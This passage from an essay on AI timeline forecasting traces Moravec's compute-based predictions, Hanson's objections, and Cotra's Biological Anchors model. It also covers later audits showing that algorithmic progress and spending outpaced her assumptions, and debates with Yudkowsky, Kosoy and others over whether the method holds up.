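The last row was partly an extrapolation. Programs of the time, running at 10 MIPS, took about an hour to find objects in clutter, so a machine a thousand times faster would need a few seconds.

Moravec saw the same pattern in reading and speech. When ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS in the late 1980s, good programs for reading printed text appeared. They used hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992, had used hundreds of hours of recordings to learn to detect words. Moravec expected learning to matter more and more as computers became more powerful.

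The journal that published Moravec's paper also printed a debate about it. He had blamed AI's slow progress on its computers, since researchers had 1-MIPS machines in 1960 and still typically had them in 1990. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whose computer determined the rate of progress. If it was the median researcher's, a funder could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving their machines to the rest. If it was the best machine anyone in the field had, Moravec had not shown how powerful that machine was.

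Hanson also suspected that Moravec's examples were unrepresentative. Many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because they thought computing power limited progress there. They had chosen problems where they thought progress was limited by how much a program knew, and Moravec's evidence didn't cover those.

Moravec replied that AI laboratories could never afford supercomputers and that cheaper substitutes had disappointed. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running a robot-mapping program on a machine with 4,096 processors, but never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, compared with 20 from his desktop computer. He agreed that intelligence needs terabytes of knowledge as well as fast processors, and hoped that a commercial robot industry would gather that knowledge. But he thought that under current circumstances "computer power is the pacing factor for AI".

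He then built a small model to test the idea. It starts with 1,000 researchers, each with a 100-MIPS computer, and assumes that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS and that the price of computing halves every year. A millionfold improvement takes 20 halvings, so the hardware is ready in year 20. Passing the computers of dismissed researchers to the others brings the date forward:

| Researchers | Computing power each, in year 1 | Hardware ready |
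|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 MIPS | Year 20 |
| 500 | 200 MIPS | Year 19 |
| 125 | 800 MIPS | Year 17 |
| 10 | 10,000 MIPS | Year 14 |

Moravec didn't believe that ten people could finish the job by year 14, because AI needed a lot of trial and error and many discoveries depended on luck. Hanson answered that the model therefore needed a production function, a formula giving the rate of discovery for any number of researchers and any amount of computing power. By then Moravec had conceded that the date depends on how many people are looking for new methods, which a chart of computer prices doesn't show.

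Luke Muehlhauser, who ran a research institute concerned with advanced AI, made the objection more generally in a 2013 Quartz article, *Robots will take our jobs, but it’s hard to say when*. He credited Hanson with the reminder that AI needs software as well as hardware. Computers had long had the power of a honeybee's brain, he pointed out, yet nobody could build a tiny robot that looked after itself outdoors and found its own energy. Moravec's conversion supports the example, since he would have rated a honeybee's roughly one million neurons at 1,000 MIPS, and by 2008 he put home computers at ten times that.

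Muehlhauser complained that people who predicted AI from Moore's law knew that software was also a difficulty but played it down. He counted at least ten paragraphs on Moore's law in a magazine article by Kevin Drum, and one sentence on the difficulty of software. But he didn't conclude that AI must be far off, because although software progress might stall, a breakthrough might also make some method 20 orders of magnitude more efficient. A forecaster who accepts his objection needs to estimate how fast software improves.

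### Cotra's four inputs

*Draft report on AI timelines*, published in 2020 by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, is the most developed forecast of this kind and includes such an estimate. The report, usually called Biological Anchors, forecasts when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated the price of a machine that could run a mind, whereas Cotra estimated the price of the computation needed to produce one, because a neural network learns its abilities during training. Forecasters measure training in FLOP, the total number of operations, and hardware speed in FLOP/s, the number of operations per second.

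Her model has four inputs: the computation that training would require with the methods of 2020, the price of computation, the most anyone would spend on one training run, and algorithmic progress. Training becomes affordable when

spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain ≥ FLOP required with 2020 methods.

Cotra's model compares the largest affordable training run, measured in effective compute, with the amount needed to train transformative AI. The largest affordable run grows every year. Cotra didn't know how much compute would be needed, so she gave that amount a probability distribution. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the distribution that falls within the largest affordable run by then.

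Cotra built the distribution by combining six comparisons with biology, the "anchors" in her report's title. They span over 20 orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* (2022). One of the lowest is the computation a person's brain performs while growing up. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs 10^24 FLOP in a billion seconds (about 32 years). The highest, at more than 10^40 FLOP, is the computation performed by the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution. Another anchor uses the size of the human genome.

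The other three anchors concern training a neural network about as large as a brain. They use roughly this formula:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples.

The three anchors differ in the middle term, which Cotra called the horizon. This is how long the network has to act before its performance can be judged. For catching a ball, that is within a second, but for starting a company it may be years. Lengthening the horizon from one second to one year multiplies the computation by about 30 million.

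Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and its cost to double every two years at first, up to a limit of 1 per cent of the largest economy's output. Her model gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's 2022 summary, *Biological Anchors*.

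The growth rates affect these dates as much as the biology does. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that Cotra's model gave about a 35 per cent chance by 2070 when superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) supplied their own figures for prices and spending. Asked directly, the median superforecaster gave 3.75 per cent, so most of them evidently didn't accept the rest of the model either.

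### What grew faster than expected

Five years of data show that Cotra's growth rates were much too low. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) compares them with measurements by Epoch AI. Cotra had expected effective compute, which combines physical computation with algorithmic progress, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Physical computation alone grew 3.6-fold a year, and algorithmic progress supplied the remaining factor of 3.0.

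Cotra's forecasts of prices and spending were fairly close. She left out the growing length of training runs, which added a little to the error. Her main error was on algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30 per cent a year, while the measured rate was 200 per cent. Because growth rates multiply, the error is best divided on a logarithmic scale, where algorithms account for about three-quarters of it.

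She had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They took six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it matched AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, and the computation required halved about every 16 months.

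That halving time means an improvement of 68 per cent a year. Cotra used a lower rate because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody can yet run a benchmark for transformative AI. On the logarithmic scale, this reduction explains a little under a third of her error. Her estimate would still have been far too low if she had used the measured rate unchanged.

Alexander attributes the rest to AlexNet being an easy target to match by 2019. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made most of the easy improvements, and hard ones. Cotra used the rate from an easy task to estimate the rate for the hardest one.

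The audit behind Alexander's account, which John Crox carried out in February 2025, tests Tom Davidson's model rather than Cotra's. Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's approach in 2023 by including AI's ability to speed up its own development. His model put full automation of the economy at around 2040. Crox replaced the model's growth rates with figures from Epoch AI. By his count, effective compute had grown about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in Davidson's model.

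Alexander reports that Epoch's numbers move the model's date to 2030, but Crox made two changes to reach that date. The new growth rates alone moved it only to late 2034. Crox also judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, so he lowered the computation needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. The two changes together gave late 2028, and after allowing for various scenarios he settled on an average of 2030. Roughly half of the shift therefore rests on the 2.5 per cent estimate, which is hard to check. Crox himself thought any figure from 1 to 10 per cent was reasonable.

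A rough calculation shows how the faster growth would change Cotra's forecast. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and her even-odds requirement was about 10^35. Growing by those twelve orders of magnitude would take just under 12 years at 10.7-fold a year, reaching the requirement in 2032, and nearly 22 years at 3.6-fold, reaching it in 2042. Cotra's median is later, at 2052, because she expected growth to slow once training runs became very expensive. Her median implies average growth of only 2.4-fold a year, so the 2032 date depends on whether the recent pace can last.

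### The share that came from cheaper chips

The growth in physical computation combines cheaper hardware with larger budgets and longer training runs. If computing per dollar improved by 49 per cent a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for recent chip purchases, the growth in effective compute divides up like this:

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of growth (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
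| Better algorithms | 3.0 | 46 per cent |
| More spending and longer training runs | 2.4 | 37 per cent |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.5 | 17 per cent |

Crox used a hardware improvement rate of 35 to 60 per cent a year, which would put hardware's share of the growth in effective compute between 13 and 20 per cent. A forecaster who knew in 2020 exactly how the price of computing would change would therefore have missed at least four-fifths of that growth. Cheaper hardware alone takes about 17 years to increase effective compute a thousandfold, while the three sources of growth together take less than three.

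Spending on AI has grown far faster than hardware prices have fallen. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Moravec's objection to using a supercomputer to imitate one person no longer held once companies could copy a trained network and sell its work to millions of customers.

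Budgets cannot keep growing at this rate for long. If Anthropic's spending quadrupled every year from $40 billion, it would pass 1 per cent of US output, about $300 billion, in roughly a year and a half. The comparison with Cotra's limit is loose, because that limit applied to a single training run and Anthropic's spending covers all its computing. Crox also expected money and electricity to start holding back growth around 2030.

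Once spending stops growing, effective compute would still grow about 4.5-fold a year if algorithms kept improving threefold a year. Hardware would then account for over a quarter of the growth, so its price would matter more to a forecast for the 2030s than it did for the 2020s. Cotra was right to expect a slowdown, but by then better algorithms and bigger budgets had already advanced AI much further than she expected.

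### Does the error refute the method?

Eliezer Yudkowsky had rejected Cotra's whole approach before anyone had data to test it. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argued that brains and computers use their resources too differently for one to set a target for the other. He thought that predicting AI by counting operations was no better than predicting it by asking when engineers could supply a computer with the 20 watts that a brain uses, which nobody would do. He also expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant, much as aircraft went from impossible in 1900 to routine in 1920 for reasons that a trend in engine power would not have captured.

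Alexander partly defends the method. He thinks no such break had occurred by February 2026, and that AI had improved mostly as Cotra assumed, through more computation and steadily better training. Researchers could still measure the improvement as effective compute, in his view. He argues that with the right rate of algorithmic progress, her model would have given roughly the dates people now find plausible. He also grants that Yudkowsky was basically right about timing. Yudkowsky had reasoned that AI would arrive before the 2050s, either because existing methods would succeed early or because people working hard on the problem would find better ones.

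A critic of Alexander's account replied that the kind of break Yudkowsky had in mind happened around 2024. Developers trained models to reason at length before answering, which improved them without a much larger training run. Each earlier generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used about 100 times as much training computation as the one before, but GPT-5 used perhaps two or three times as much as GPT-4. Alexander knew about this change and thought it too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. Long reasoning also costs money every time someone uses the model, which limits how far developers can extend it.

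Alexander and his critic also disagree about the anchors. Alexander points out that the extreme ones roughly cancel out, so keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. His critic replies that if a government economist put some weight on economic collapse and some on a miraculous boom, the average might look sensible, but nobody should trust the process that produced it.

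More broadly, the critic argues that back-of-the-envelope estimates often work surprisingly well because the errors in rough guesses partly cancel. If a forecaster multiplies five estimates, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the result is typically off by a factor of only 2^√5, or about 4.7. The method fails when one of the guesses has no connection to the facts, and averaging several such guesses doesn't help.

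Effective compute has so far grown fairly smoothly, which supports Alexander's view of growth and the left side of Cotra's inequality, the amount of computation available. Yudkowsky's main objection, which he made with his comparison with watts, concerns the right side, the amount of computation that would be enough. That objection remains untested because nobody can check the required amount until a machine passes the relevant test, and the machine might do so with a thousandth of the expected computation.

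In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms but still found the model useful for setting limits on the date. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that this works if engineers can always find methods at least as efficient as the ones evolution found. Matching biology's computation then gives a latest date, and better methods can only bring it forward. The audit is consistent with such a limit. But Cotra also published probabilities for early dates, and according to Alexander she gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the current median forecast.

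Cotra's model was too confident partly because it used a single value for each growth rate. Marius Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data, made this criticism in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) and used faster algorithmic progress, which gave a median of 2036. A range for algorithmic progress from 30 to 200 per cent a year would have covered both Cotra's guess and the later measurement. Over ten years, the low end multiplies effective compute by 14 and the high end by 59,000. With that range, Cotra would have had to give much more weight to early dates.

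### How fast do algorithms improve?

Estimates of algorithmic progress have risen since the audit. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* still puts the rate at about threefold a year, from better training techniques and better data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts many AI tests on a common scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same test. It estimates that efficiency grows about sixfold a year.

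After five years, effective compute is 32 times higher at the sixfold annual rate than at the threefold rate. Cheaper chips take nearly nine years to deliver a gain that large. If the sixfold rate is right and physical computation grew 3.6-fold a year, hardware prices account for only 13 per cent of the growth in effective compute.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025. Kaplan added that outsiders had typically overestimated the computation behind Anthropic's models. Analysts who make this mistake attribute too little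 of a model's performance to its algorithms, so they may understate algorithmic progress.

All these figures depend on how hard a task the analyst chooses. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a comparison of old and new chess programs. A modern program could win the 1995 computer chess championship with about one-fiftieth of the computing power the winner used, while modern hardware would cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of 1,000. Judged by that target, hardware contributed much more than software. But if the target is the level of play of 2015, software looks far more important, because the 1995 program hardly improves with extra computing power once it already has a lot.

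Effective compute treats a better algorithm as equivalent to some multiple of the hardware, but for some tasks no multiple is large enough. Kosoy asked whether anyone could make a 1960s chatbot compete with GPT-3 by giving it a faster computer. Nobody could, so the measure can't assign a finite value to an algorithm that makes an impossible task possible.

The table of shares also understates hardware's contribution to AI progress, because researchers need computers to discover better algorithms. Carl Shulman, another researcher who commented on the essay, argued that cheaper computing lets researchers run more experiments and makes it worth developing methods that work only at large scale. He noted that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude over the history of AI, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. Kosoy objected that a constant number of researchers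 still produces new algorithms every year, so one can infer little about their contribution from the slow growth in their number. Kaplan's statement is partly consistent with Shulman's view, since he credited algorithms with most of the gains but called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Moravec's thesis therefore holds in a weaker form. AI has advanced as researchers got more computing power, but most of that power came from larger budgets, and much of its effect came from helping researchers find better methods. The price per transistor or per gigabyte doesn't measure the growth in budgets or the improvement in methods.

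Employers have gained from the same improvements. Epoch AI found that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Chips' performance per dollar grows only 1.5-fold a year, which explains very little of that fall.

### Plausible dates and the reasons behind them

The two families of forecasts were wrong in opposite directions. Kurzweil expected a brain's worth of RAM to cost $1,000 in 2023, but it cost at least 160 times as much. Cotra was nearly right about the price of computing, but AI improved so much faster than she expected that her median date of 2052 now looks decades late to many forecasters. Because 2052 is still far off, this judgement is based on measured growth and other people's forecasts.

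Hardware was more expensive than the early forecasters expected, yet some of their dates for capable machines now look reasonable. Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that computers would pass for human in conversation by 2029. He expected annual doublings in computing per dollar to let a $1,000 personal computer match a brain, but the doublings did not continue. His date may still turn out right because companies spent billions of dollars on data centres and improved their algorithms, which more than made up for the slower chips.

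Moravec has a stronger case for having been right for the reasons he gave. His price forecast for the 2020s is about on schedule, and in 1998 he described several features of current AI. He expected that as computers grew more powerful, programs would learn most of what they contain. He proposed training them on large central machines, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the computer in a robot, and copying the results into many robots. He also told Hanson that Microsoft or another company might give its researchers much more computing power, which would speed up their work, though perhaps not in proportion.

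Moravec was less successful at predicting the order in which abilities would arrive. He expected commercial robots to drive progress, because a robot cannot rely on a person to see and move for it. Instead, language models learned from text that people had already written and reached office work first. A comment on Yudkowsky's essay quotes a prediction from Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* that robots half a century later would reason astonishingly better than people but see and move only about as well. Machines now reason much better than they move, so that forecast may still hold.

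In 2003, Marshall Brain guessed, without offering support, that algorithms would improve significantly within 20 years. That guess has held up at least as well as his chart of Intel processors.
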